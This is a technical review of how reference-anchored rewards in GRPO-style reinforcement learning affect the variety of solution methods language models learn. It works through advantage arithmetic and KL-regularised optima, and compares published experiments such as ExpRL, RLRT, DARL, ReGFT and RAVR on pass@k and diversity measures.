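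Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that, in the same run, a model learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times but stopped solving a larger number of others. A policy can therefore learn to solve new problems even as its pass@k falls. When they updated the policy only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on both hard benchmarks.

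### Four correct rollouts

A similarity reward favors correct solutions that resemble the reference, while an outcome reward scores all correct solutions equally. Suppose each correct rollout receives $1 + 0.5s$, where $s$ is its similarity to the reference and 0.5 is the weight used in SPEAR. In a group of four correct rollouts, two follow the reference's route with $s = 0.8$ and receive 1.4, and two take another valid route with $s = 0.2$ and receive 1.1.

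The rewards are 1.4, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.1. Their mean is 1.25 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so GRPO gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. With an outcome reward, all four advantages would be zero because all four answers are correct. The similarity term makes GRPO push the model away from the valid route in the two lower-scoring solutions as strongly as if their answers were wrong.

Reducing the weight doesn't help. For a weight $w$, and with $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ as the mean and standard deviation of the similarities, the advantage is

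$$A_i = \frac{(1 + w s_i) - (1 + w\bar{s})}{w\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

The weight $w$ cancels, so if $w$ is 0.005, the rewards are 1.004 and 1.001 but the advantages are still +1 and −1. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the same result for a bonus based on the model's own confidence. Their software adds 10⁻⁶ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but in the four-rollout example that constant would matter only for weights of a few millionths.

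The same cancellation happens when every rollout fails, if wrong answers can earn similarity points. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested it on an agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation and earned a small bonus for predicting what it would observe next. Bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of about the same size, and the agent's success rate ended at 1 percent or less each time. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to the level of training without the bonus. The bonus rewarded prediction accuracy rather than similarity to a solution, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that a similarity reward would do as much damage.

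The weight does matter in a group with both right and wrong answers. The next table adds four wrong rollouts, which get no reward because of a correctness gate. It also shows the advantages under Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Method and group | Weight 0.5, reference's route | Weight 0.5, other route | Weight 0.05, reference's route | Weight 0.05, other route |
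|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 right | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| GRPO, 4 right and 4 wrong | +1.22 | +0.75 | +1.03 | +0.97 |
| Dr. GRPO, 4 right | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.015 | −0.015 |
| Dr. GRPO, 4 right and 4 wrong | +0.78 | +0.48 | +0.53 | +0.50 |

When a group includes failures, both valid routes have positive advantages, as in the GAR example. All-correct groups become common as the policy masters a question. At a success rate of 95 percent, two thirds of groups of eight are entirely correct, compared with 0.4 percent at a success rate of 50 percent. In the run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, groups with at least seven of eight rollouts correct grew from 16.0 to 64.3 percent of the training weight. Pressure against other valid routes would grow similarly during training.

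On very hard scientific questions, most groups contain only failures. A reward without a correctness gate then pushes the policy away from every unfinished attempt that differs from the reference, including promising ones. A gate prevents this, but it does not protect a valid route that differs from the reference when every attempt in the group is correct. Ignoring all-correct groups, or using the plain outcome reward for them, would protect such a route.

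### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra influence to very easy or very hard questions. Without the division, making the weight ten times smaller also makes the push against the other route ten times smaller. Murphy (2024) shows in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* that RLOO, another common method, differs from Dr. GRPO only by a constant factor. In the four-rollout example, its advantages would be +0.2 and −0.2 with a weight of 0.5.

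Small pushes in the same direction can still add up over many updates. Dr. GRPO makes the weight matter again, but the reward still favors some valid routes over others.

Removing the division also has a price on hard questions. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with large groups and an outcome reward, GRPO values a small improvement in the success rate $p$ in proportion to

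$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

GRPO gives an improvement a weight of 2 at a success rate of one half and about 10 at one in a hundred, while Dr. GRPO gives it the same weight at any success rate. A team working on questions that the policy rarely solves may want the larger weight.

Experiments disagree on whether dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards helps. *GDPO* (2026) trained a model to use tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. Removing the division barely changed average accuracy (29.3 percent, against 30.2 with it), but the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76 percent to zero. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing it improved both quality and variety when the reward came from a noisy preference model. Similarity scores are also dense and noisy, so the second result is probably the better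 guide to them, although neither experiment used a reference solution.

### How far the preference can go

The four-rollout example gives the direction of one update. To see where training might end, consider a policy that maximizes its expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution. Setting the derivative for each possible text to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one, yields

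$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + \frac{R(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

For two correct solutions $a$ and $b$, the constant and the reward for correctness cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,(s_a - s_b)}{\beta}\right)$$

With a weight of 0.5, a similarity gap of 0.6 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the exponent is 3, so the odds of using the reference's route rise by a factor of about 20. If the starting model uses the two routes equally often, the optimal policy uses the reference's route 95 percent of the time. With an outcome reward, the split would stay even.

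A smaller weight helps here, unlike in an all-correct GRPO group. A weight of 0.05 would give a 57 to 43 split. However, only the ratio of the weight to the KL coefficient matters, and some teams use very small coefficients. Gwak and Ritter use 0.001, so a weight of 0.005 would again produce a 95 to 5 split.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove in general that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by enough relative to the penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. A stronger penalty can keep the strategies closer to their original proportions, but it also holds back learning. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, a penalty strong enough to match the variety of the paper's own method gave lower average accuracy than that method, but higher accuracy on two of the task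 types.

The 95-to-5 result depends on several assumptions:

- Training reaches the optimum, and the policy can give any probability to any text. Real models may do worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't represent the ideal distribution, a small KL coefficient tends to drive it towards a few valid outputs.
- Every rollout on a route has the same similarity. In practice the scores vary, and the exponential favours the rollouts closest to the reference, so wording can narrow within a route too.
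- The reward enters the objective directly. GRPO rescales it separately in every group, so the formula doesn't describe GRPO exactly.
- The penalty is the one in the formula. Song and colleagues note that GRPO's usual estimate of it has a biased gradient and in effect penalizes the reverse comparison, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$. Applied to this example, the solution for that penalty in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a split of 86 to 14.

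Some recipes, including that of Liu and colleagues, set the KL coefficient to zero. Nothing in the objective then limits the preference for similarity, so the optimal policy produces only the correct solutions most similar to the reference. A short training run may stop long before reaching that optimum.

### What each kind of reference constrains

How much two valid solutions differ in their similarity to the reference depends on what the reward compares. A reward that gives both solutions the same score creates no preference between them, however large its weight.

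| What the reward compares | What costs a correct solution reward | Likely gap between valid routes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Different phrasing, even of the same method | Often large, but so is the gap between phrasings |
| Embedding of the whole text | Different emphasis, style or content | Hard to predict |
| Ordered steps | Different steps, or the same steps in another order | Large |
| Named concepts | Leaving out concepts in the reference | Small if both routes use the same concepts |
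| Rubric | Missing a criterion | Depends on whether the criteria prescribe a method |
| Short final answer | Reasoning that leaves the policy less sure of the answer | Usually small |

Rewarding similar wording is the tightest constraint, but rewarding the same ordered steps may do more to limit the variety of methods a model tries. Lee and colleagues found word overlap and embeddings more sensitive to phrasing than to method, so a policy trained on either might first settle on the reference's phrasing. A reward for matching an ordered list of steps tolerates some changes of phrasing but directly penalizes a different derivation.

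Rubrics can constrain the method without appearing to. In the heat-engine problem, one criterion in the invented rubric requires the solver to find that the refrigerator draws in 4 J per joule of work. A solver could instead equate the entropy entering and leaving the refrigerator and never calculate that figure. This correct solution would score 0.92 instead of 1. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, that difference would shift an even split between the two methods to about 69 to 31 in favor of the one that calculates the figure. Giving credit for any valid account of the refrigerator's energy balance would avoid the problem.

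A yes-or-no check of the final answer gives every correct reasoning trace the same reward. A likelihood reward is nearly as permissive, but it favours traces that make the policy more certain of the reference answer. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.95 after one trace and 0.80 after another, VeriFree's reward differs by 0.15. With the same KL coefficient, an even split between the two traces becomes about 82 to 18 in favour of the first. The preference can be stronger when the reference answer is a full explanation or proof.

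Using more than one reference would loosen any of these constraints. If each valid route had its own reference and the reward used the highest similarity to any of them, the gap could disappear. Routes nobody had written down would still be at a disadvantage.

### When narrowing matters

A policy can become less varied simply because it makes fewer kinds of mistake. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* separates these effects by splitting the entropy of a policy's complete responses $Y$ according to their reward $R$:

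$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_{+}\,H(Y \mid R=1) + p_{-}\,H(Y \mid R=0)$$

The first term measures uncertainty about success. The other two measure the spread among correct responses and the spread among failed ones, each weighted by how often such responses occur. A fall in the last term, for failed responses, is usually welcome. Correct responses have become more alike only if $H(Y \mid R=1)$ falls, and even then the cause may be more uniform wording rather than fewer solution methods.

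Losing one method does little harm if the remaining one works on every problem the model will face. Many textbook questions have one standard method, and a consistent derivation may be easier to check. Gai and colleagues tested a bonus for solutions that the starting model found unlikely. It helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but did worse than plain GRPO on MATH-500, where problems have fewer solutions. Narrowing may even be worthwhile on questions the model almost never solves, since it has few, if any, working methods to lose and the reference may supply its first.

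Narrowing can hurt performance when a preference learned on one problem carries over to another. Suppose the policy initially split its attempts evenly between two routes, training changed the split to 95 to 5, and only the less-used route solves a new problem. If that route always works when tried, pass@1 falls from 50 to 5 percent, and pass@16 falls from nearly 100 to 56 percent. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes the route falls from over 99 to 34 percent, so the policy also has fewer opportunities to relearn it.

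More sampling may not recover lost solutions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured the graph correctly in all eight attempts at each of 128 problems, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts per problem missed many known solutions. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from reinforcement learning.

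Huang and colleagues argue that a model's loss of strategies can eventually destroy its accuracy too. They trained models from two families with five versions of reinforcement learning, two of which included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In every case, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose and then dropped abruptly. Their alternative method, which prompts the model to try different strategies and balances how fast each one improves, avoided the drop. Because this method changes both the prompts and the objective, the comparison doesn't prove that the loss of strategies caused the drop.

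For research problems, the most serious harm may be that similarity rewards discourage new derivations, an effect that pass@k on existing benchmarks can't reveal. A new derivation may be shorter than the reference solution, or may work where the reference relies on a poor approximation. If it reaches the same answer, an outcome reward gives it full credit, but a similarity reward gives it less because it differs from the reference.

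## Does anchoring narrow or widen exploration in experiments?

In theory, a similarity reward could narrow exploration when the policy already has several ways to solve a problem and widen it when the policy has none. Testing this directly would mean training the same model with and without the anchor and counting the distinct correct strategies it uses on each problem. Existing experiments use weaker measures, and some anchor the policy to its own successful rollouts instead of a stored reference.

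### Overfitting to one wording

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARL* that likelihood rewards such as RLPR's make the policy overfit to the reference answer. The policy may then lose the ability to express the same answer in other ways.

Their remedy also looks at the answer $y$ that the policy actually wrote. Let $r(y)$ be the mean probability of an answer's tokens after the policy's reasoning trace. With the default settings, the reward is

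$$R = 0.99\,r(y^*) + 0.01\,\Delta\;\mathbb{I}\big[\Delta \le r(y^*)/10\big], \qquad \Delta = \max\big(0,\; r(y^*) - r(y)\big)$$

If the reference answer has a mean probability of 0.80 and the largest allowed gap is 0.08, a written answer at 0.75 earns a bonus and one at 0.70 does not. The assumption is that two answers with nearly the same probability after the same reasoning probably mean the same thing. Conditional Expectation Reward makes a similar assumption, and it gave partial credit to 13 when the correct answer was 14.

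The bonus can't exceed 0.001, while the main term can reach 0.99. GRPO would magnify the bonus only in groups where all traces give the reference answer about the same probability.

With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL's reported gain over RLPR was large on seven tests of logic, programming and writing, where the average rose from 37.0 to 46.5, but small on six reasoning benchmarks, where it rose from 50.0 to 51.3. GPQA rose from 37.6 to 39.4, while MMLU-Pro and TheoremQA fell slightly. Adding DARL's bonus to VeriFree raised its average on the seven tests from 43.6 to 44.8.

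The diversity bonus accounts for less than half of the larger gain over RLPR. Huang and colleagues also trained a version with the bonus set to zero, which leaves essentially RLPR's reward. On three of the seven tests, this version averaged 59.2, compared with 52.8 for the published RLPR model and 62.6 for DARL, so the bonus adds about 3.5 of the 9.8 points.

The evidence on diversity is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. In the middle of training, DARL's policy had higher entropy than RLPR's. Later, DARL's entropy levelled off while RLPR's kept rising, so RLPR's policy didn't simply collapse. Another test measured the probability each policy assigned to reference answers reworded by DeepSeek-V3. DARL's policy gave them higher probability than RLPR's did, but it also gave higher probability to the original wording. The result may therefore reflect more confidence in the right answer, however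 it is worded, rather than more diversity.

Neither measure covers the variety of reasoning, and both compare DARL only with RLPR. They show the effect of adding a diversity term to an anchored reward, but not whether the anchor had narrowed the policy more than an outcome reward would have.

### Rewarding departures from a known solution

*Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tried pushing a successful policy away from a known solution. Its method, RLRT, puts a correct solution into the prompt of a second copy of the policy, called the teacher. In correct rollouts, RLRT gives more credit to tokens that are less probable under the teacher than under the ordinary policy.

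Suppose the policy assigns a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher assigns it 0.2. The ratio is 1.5, and at the usual starting strength RLRT multiplies the token's advantage by 1.25, halfway between 1 and the ratio. A cap limits the ratio's effect. RLSD, which CEPO builds on, inverts the ratio and would reduce this token's advantage in a correct rollout. RLSD's teacher is given the stored answer, while RLRT's is given another correct rollout from the same policy.

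The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The first number is single-attempt accuracy and the second is pass@16.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.8 / 47.7 | 27.7 / 50.3 | 38.6 / 63.5 |
| GRPO | 31.7 / 53.2 | 35.2 / 55.4 | 70.4 / 86.9 |
| RLSD | 28.8 / 50.2 | 33.2 / 52.9 | 67.8 / 83.3 |
| RLRT | 37.4 / 58.2 | 39.4 / 65.5 | 72.0 / 89.1 |

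RLSD, the only method here with a stored anchor, has a lower pass@16 than GRPO on all three models. Narrower exploration would produce this result, but so would worse training overall, and RLSD's single-attempt accuracy is also lower. The comparison is also slightly uneven because GRPO, unlike the other two methods, ran without dividing by the standard deviation.

RLRT's lead in pass@16 reached 10 points on Qwen3-8B-Base. It also changed the policy more than the other methods did. At positions where the trained model differed clearly from the starting model, GRPO and RLSD kept about 80 percent of the starting model's top candidates for the next token, while RLRT kept only about half of the top 20.

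Whether RLRT taught new methods is less clear. The policy favoured tokens such as "wait", "another" and "consider" more than the teacher did, while the teacher favoured tokens such as "final", "correct" and "conclude". A model that has already been given a solution has little need to consider alternatives. RLRT may therefore work by preserving search and self-checking, which help on hard problems whatever method the policy uses.

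An intervention by Kim and colleagues supports this reading. On problems the policy rarely solved, they inserted the words "Wait, let me reconsider" where the policy's and teacher's predictions differed most. Before training, this corrected about 18 percent of wrong attempts, twice the rate for insertion at a random position. After 100 steps of RLRT, it corrected over 40 percent.

The theory behind RLRT is in tension with its method. It uses the same Bayesian argument as Contrastive Policy Optimization (CPO), which holds that a token lowers the chance of success if it becomes less likely when a solution is shown. Taken literally, this means RLRT reinforces the less promising choices. CPO instead gives such tokens slightly less credit, yet it also beat GRPO. A possible explanation is that the teacher is given only one solution, so a low probability can mean either an error or a different valid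 route. RLRT's correctness gate removes errors that led to a wrong answer but keeps harmless errors and valid alternatives.

### Two reports of preserved variety

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reference-based reward doesn't reduce diversity. Its method, RLVRR, is for general instructions. A language model extracts key points from a reference response, with a few keywords for each, and the reward measures how well the attempt reproduces the keywords in order. The reward scores each key point against whichever of three references matches best. Short programs also check length and formatting.

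After training, the team sampled five responses to each prompt and computed Self-BLEU, the word overlap among a model's own responses. Lower values mean more varied wording. With Qwen2.5-3B, RLVRR scored 24.0, training with a preference-based reward model scored 23.9, and Qwen's instruction-tuned model scored 23.7. Taking the best of five responses improved on the ordinary score by roughly two points for both RLVRR and the reward-model version.

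RLVRR's wording is no more uniform than that of comparable trained models. The keywords make up only about 15 percent of a reference, which leaves the policy free to vary the rest. But Self-BLEU doesn't distinguish new strategies from new phrasings, and the prompts are open-ended instructions with no derivations to compare. Training with one reference instead of three lowered the average score only from 31.1 to 30.7. The paper reports no Self-BLEU for the one-reference version, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra references preserve variety.

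In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) reward conformity without a stored reference. Their method, GRPO-ROAR, gives each correct rollout a bonus for its average similarity to the other rollouts in the group, measured by embeddings and word overlap in equal parts. When every answer in a group is correct, the bonus favours the most common line of reasoning, just as a similarity reward favours the reference's.

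They do this because unusual solutions are more often unsound. They compared the most and least typical correct traces for each of 126 problems, using annotators who did not know which was which. Unresolved errors or inadequate support appeared in 35 percent of the least typical traces and 22 percent of the most typical. But 31 percent of the least typical traces were sound throughout, and the bonus also rewards those less.

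In the main run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO-ROAR raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 49.5 to 55.5 percent. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave a smaller gain of 1.7 points, from 51.6 to 53.4 percent (the gain was calculated before rounding). With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 74.7 to 76.1 percent. The standard deviations are between 1.3 and 2.1 points, so the benefit is uncertain at both sizes.

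In the main run, pass@4 was 66.2 percent with GRPO and 68.3 percent with GRPO-ROAR. Going from one attempt to four added 16.7 percentage points for GRPO and 12.8 for GRPO-ROAR. GRPO-ROAR may have gained less because its attempts were more alike, or because it was already more accurate with one attempt.

Son and colleagues checked for convergence by measuring the share of problems on which at least three of four attempts gave the same final answer. It was 48.8 percent with GRPO-ROAR and 48.7 percent with GRPO. This check does not measure diversity of reasoning, which is the main concern, because it counts four different derivations of one answer the same as four copies of one derivation.

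The better evidence concerns soundness. On 100 problems that four trained models had all answered correctly, annotators found unresolved errors or inadequate support in 18 percent of GRPO-ROAR's solutions and 32 percent of GRPO's. If some of the variety that conformity removes is faulty derivations, losing it is a benefit. On open scientific problems, where a correct but unusual derivation may be the most valuable one, the loss of variety could outweigh that benefit.

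### Partial credit before outcome training

The case that anchoring widens exploration starts with problems on which every rollout fails. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. In the first stage of training on these problems, a judge with access to the reference solution grades each attempt from 1 to 5, and the grade is rescaled to a reward between 0 and 1. The policy never sees the reference. The second stage drops the reference solutions and uses ordinary GRPO with outcome rewards.

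A second version of ExpRL grades the attempt after each section and credits each section after the first with the change in score. If the scores after three sections are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.50, the second section gets +0.50 and the third gets −0.25. The first section gets its own score minus the final score, which here is −0.25.

Under its instructions, the judge may credit a single step that takes a different approach from the reference only if the step supports the same intermediate claims. Such a reward should discourage other methods, at least on problems where the policy can produce them.

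The next table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks. In self-distillation, the policy learns to imitate, token by token, the predictions of a copy of the model that is given the reference.

| First stage | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@1 after outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 68.4 | – |
| SFT on the references | 4.8 | 30.0 | 24.7 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 44.0 | 69.0 | 48.2 |
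| Self-distillation | 41.8 | 67.4 | 48.8 |
| ExpRL, whole attempt | 46.4 | 71.0 | 51.9 |
| ExpRL, by section | 46.6 | 70.3 | 51.3 |

Four of the five trained methods use the reference solutions, and the results depend heavily on how they use them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the references more than halved pass@16, a far larger loss than SPEAR's after too much SFT. Self-distillation lowered pass@16 slightly. Only ExpRL clearly raised it, by about 2 to 2.5 points over the untrained model and 1.3 to 2 points over GRPO.

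These gains are modest and were measured before the second stage, outcome training, which usually reduces variety. Xiang and colleagues report only pass@1 for that stage, so it is unknown how much of the wider coverage remains after it.

Claude Sonnet 4 also labelled the rollouts by type of solution, such as casework or coordinates, and by reasoning behaviour. ExpRL increased verification, self-correction and backtracking. The solution-type labels could have been used to count distinct methods per problem, but the published comparison covers only the reasoning behaviours.

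### ExpRL on science questions

Xiang and colleagues report the only pass@k results on science in this group of studies. They trained Qwen3-8B on 4,001 examples, 37 percent of them scientific, with a smaller 4-billion-parameter model as the judge. The results are pass@1 and pass@16 scores after the first stage.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | ExpRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.6 / 88.8 | 53.4 / 84.4 | 53.5 / 85.3 |
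| Olympiad physics | 35.9 / 64.1 | 40.4 / 68.2 | 44.3 / 68.7 |
| Four mathematics tests | 15.4 / 41.8 | 24.9 / 52.6 | 31.0 / 53.8 |

On GPQA, pass@16 fell with both rewards. This is weak evidence that exploration narrowed, because varied guessing raises pass@16 on multiple-choice questions. The SFT model, for example, had the highest pass@16 (90.7) but the lowest pass@1 (37.8).

On the olympiad problems, which are a better test, ExpRL beat GRPO by 3.9 points on single attempts but by only 0.5 on pass@16. So in physics, the reference made the policy more reliable but did little to change which problems it could solve at all.

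The 4-billion-parameter judge uses the reference. Its average error rate on mathematics and science was 11 to 18 percent with the correct solution, 25 to 39 percent without a solution, and 37 to 50 percent with a solution to the wrong problem. However, the team didn't train a policy with the same judge and no reference, so part of ExpRL's advantage over GRPO may come from having a graded score rather than from the reference.

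### Letting the policy see part of the solution

A reference can also help the policy produce its own training examples. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* does this with a method called ReGFT. The model reads the first 80 percent of a human solution as a hint, but has to solve the problem from the beginning in its own words. It is then fine-tuned on its correct solutions, both hinted and unaided, to problems that it solves less than a quarter of the time. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards follows.

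The model solved 68.6 percent of 4,428 olympiad problems unaided and 70.8 percent with hints, given 64 attempts at each problem. It solved 5.9 percent of the problems only with hints and 3.6 percent only without them. Some of these differences are due to luck, but a human solution can evidently lead the model away from a method that would have worked. ReGFT avoids losing such methods by training on solutions produced both with and without hints.

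The paper compares ReGFT with ReFT, which uses only the model's unaided correct solutions. The accuracies below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns differ in the number of rollouts per problem during reinforcement learning.

| Starting point | Training problems, pass@64 | Accuracy before RL | After RL, 16 rollouts | After RL, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 55.8 |
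| ReFT | 70.2 | 46.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| ReGFT | 72.5 | 46.4 | 53.7 | 57.3 |

Before reinforcement learning, ReGFT is no more accurate than ReFT, but it can solve more of the training problems, which gives it a 1.5-point lead with 64 rollouts. After reinforcement learning, the researchers estimated pass@$k$ using 1,024 samples per problem. ReGFT's advantage lasted as $k$ grew, while ReFT's faded. They suggest that ReFT reinforces solutions the model already favours, whereas ReGFT's hints add some that it wouldn't have found.

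Increasing the group size from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem helped more than the references did. It raised the untrained model's final accuracy by 4.6 points, even though each training step used the same total number of rollouts, spread over fewer problems. A team with few good references could therefore get much of the benefit by sampling more rollouts per problem.

### Reasoning with the answer in view

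*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires only the reference answer, not a worked solution. The policy sees the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it, as if working on the question for the first time. Training then makes the reasoning the policy writes without the answer more similar to the reasoning it writes with it.

The argument again uses Bayes' rule. If $s(z)$ is the probability of the reference answer after trace $z$, and $\mu$ is its average over ordinary traces, then

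$$\pi_\theta(z \mid q, y^*) = \frac{s(z)}{\mu}\,\pi_\theta(z \mid q)$$

Suppose one trace in ten gives the answer a probability of 0.8 and the rest give it 0.05. The average probability is 0.125, so seeing the answer raises the share of good traces from 10 percent to 64 percent. Two traces that support the answer equally well keep their relative frequency, so in theory this kind of guidance doesn't favour one valid route over another.

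A model that is given the answer may work backwards and write a plausible justification instead of reasoning it could have found without the answer. Lin and colleagues tested this on 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed eight times. When given the answers, the model produced reasoning for more than half of the questions that GPT-5 judged coherent and free of any sign that the model had seen the answer.

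The answer also determines the reward. The reward for an informed trace is the amount by which it raises the answer's log-probability above the average for ordinary traces, adjusted for length, or zero if it falls below that average. This reward also determines how strongly the policy's ordinary reasoning moves towards that trace.

After training on general questions, the model scored as follows:

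| Training | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.5 | 53.5 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 35.0 | 55.2 | 42.7 |
| DAPO | 35.4 | 54.8 | 41.1 |
| RLPR | 30.9 | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| RAVR | 40.9 | 55.9 | 42.9 |

RAVR's lead on GPQA is about 11 questions, but its leads elsewhere are under one point. After training on mathematics instead, RAVR scored 34.6 on GPQA and DAPO scored 34.8. The untrained model's GPQA score is below chance, so learning the answer format may again explain part of every gain.

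RAVR with groups of eight also matched or beat GRPO with groups of 24. It saves less compute than the difference in group size implies, because it has to sample both informed and ordinary traces.

The main results don't include pass@k, so they show better accuracy but don't show whether the model explored more widely. Its word choices are weak, mixed evidence. On GPQA it used "wait" less often and "therefore" more often than the GRPO model. Kim and colleagues saw the same shift towards certainty in a teacher that was given a solution. But on mathematics the model used "alternatively" more often.

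### Paying for variety

A diversity bonus rewards a rollout for differing from the others in its group, so it is an obvious remedy for an anchor that favours one route. DIVER, a method from 2025, measures these differences between whole solutions. In experiments with DIVER, giving the bonus to incorrect rollouts harmed training.

For example, suppose all four responses in a group fail. Three make the same small mistake and have diversity scores of 0.3, while the fourth is nonsense and scores 0.9. If their rewards differ only in the diversity bonus, GRPO gives the nonsense an advantage of 1.73 and each near miss −0.58. Strange failures are the easiest way to earn the bonus because there are far more ways to be wrong than right.

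RLRT must limit its weighting to correct rollouts for a similar reason. When Kim and colleagues also applied the weighting to failed rollouts, entropy and response length grew without limit and training collapsed around step 40.

A gate doesn't guarantee that the extra variety is sound. Son and colleagues also audited DRA-GRPO, which gives more weight to rollouts that differ from the others. They found unresolved errors or inadequate support in 37 percent of its correct solutions, compared with 32 percent for GRPO. Its pass@4 was 63.7 percent, below GRPO's 66.2. DRA-GRPO was a published model from another team, so differences in training may explain some of the gap on both measures.

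In Kim and colleagues' tests on two mathematics competitions, DIVER raised pass@k slightly above GRPO's, mostly at large $k$. RLRT did better than DIVER at every $k$ from 1 to 256, while a simple bonus for token entropy did no better than GRPO.

A diversity bonus also offsets an anchor only to a limited extent. Take the earlier group of four correct rollouts, in which the reference's route scores 1.4 and the other route 1.1. Add a bonus of $v$ times the share of the other rollouts that use a different route. With two rollouts on each route, all four get the same bonus, so the preference for the reference is unchanged. If training shifts the group to three rollouts on the reference's route and one on the other, the lone rollout gets $v$ and the rest get $v/3$, so the lone rollout scores higher once $v$ exceeds 0.45. The bonus can keep an uncommon route from disappearing, but only if some rollouts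 still use it.

### What the comparisons isolate

The studies use references in different ways, and most of them measure something other than the number of methods a policy tries.

| Method | Role of the reference | Evidence about exploration | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | Reward | Entropy, probability of reworded answers | Accuracy only |
| RLRT | Guides credit (a correct rollout, not a stored reference) | Pass@k, changes in token choice | None |
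| RLVRR | Reward | Self-BLEU, best of five | Accuracy on school science |
| GRPO-ROAR | Reward (other rollouts, not a stored reference) | Pass@4, agreement on answers | Accuracy on some quantitative problems |
| ExpRL | Reward, first stage only | Pass@k, entropy, reasoning behaviours | Pass@16 on GPQA and physics |
| ReGFT | Hints for writing training data | Pass@k | None |
| RAVR | Guidance and reward | Counts of marker words | Accuracy only |

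Comparing ReGFT with ReFT comes closest to isolating the effect of a stored reference, because ReFT follows the same procedure without the hints. But ReGFT uses the reference to create training data, and using it in a reward may affect exploration differently. Among the reward methods, DARL isolates the effect of its diversity bonus rather than that of the anchor. Comparing ExpRL with GRPO doesn't isolate the reference either, because ExpRL adds both a reference and a graded score.

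None of the seven counts the strategies a policy uses, and pass@k can't replace such a count. For example, a policy could learn one strategy for each of ten problems it could never solve before, while dropping from two strategies to one on fifty others. Its pass@16 would rise even though it used forty fewer strategies in total. The gains from ExpRL and ReGFT are good evidence that references help a policy solve more problems, but those gains could occur even if the policy uses fewer strategies per problem.

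The evidence for widening is therefore stronger than the evidence for narrowing, but it bears on a different question and comes mostly from mathematics. In physics, the one scientific subject with a usable pass@k comparison, training with the anchored reward led to almost exactly as many solved problems as training with the outcome reward.

ExpRL's order of training is a sensible default for a team training on science now. It applies the anchor while most groups contain only failures and removes it before groups with only correct answers become common.

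## Do models learn to resemble the reference without being right?

When most groups contain only failures, nearly all the attempts that an anchored reward ranks are wrong. The ranking helps only if the top attempts are closer to a correct solution in substance, not just in vocabulary or style. The reward can give credit to a wrong solution that looks right (a false positive) or withhold it from a right solution that looks different (a false negative). One scoring rule can make both errors. SPEAR, for example, deducted the same amount for a chemically wrong step as it would have for a correct step that was worded differently.

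### Which error does more harm in training?

Most of the evidence comes from outcome rewards with faulty checkers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of them. Suppose a checker makes random errors, accepting wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejecting right ones at a rate $\rho^-$. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right one earns $1-\rho^-$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so what matters is the gap between them:

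$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

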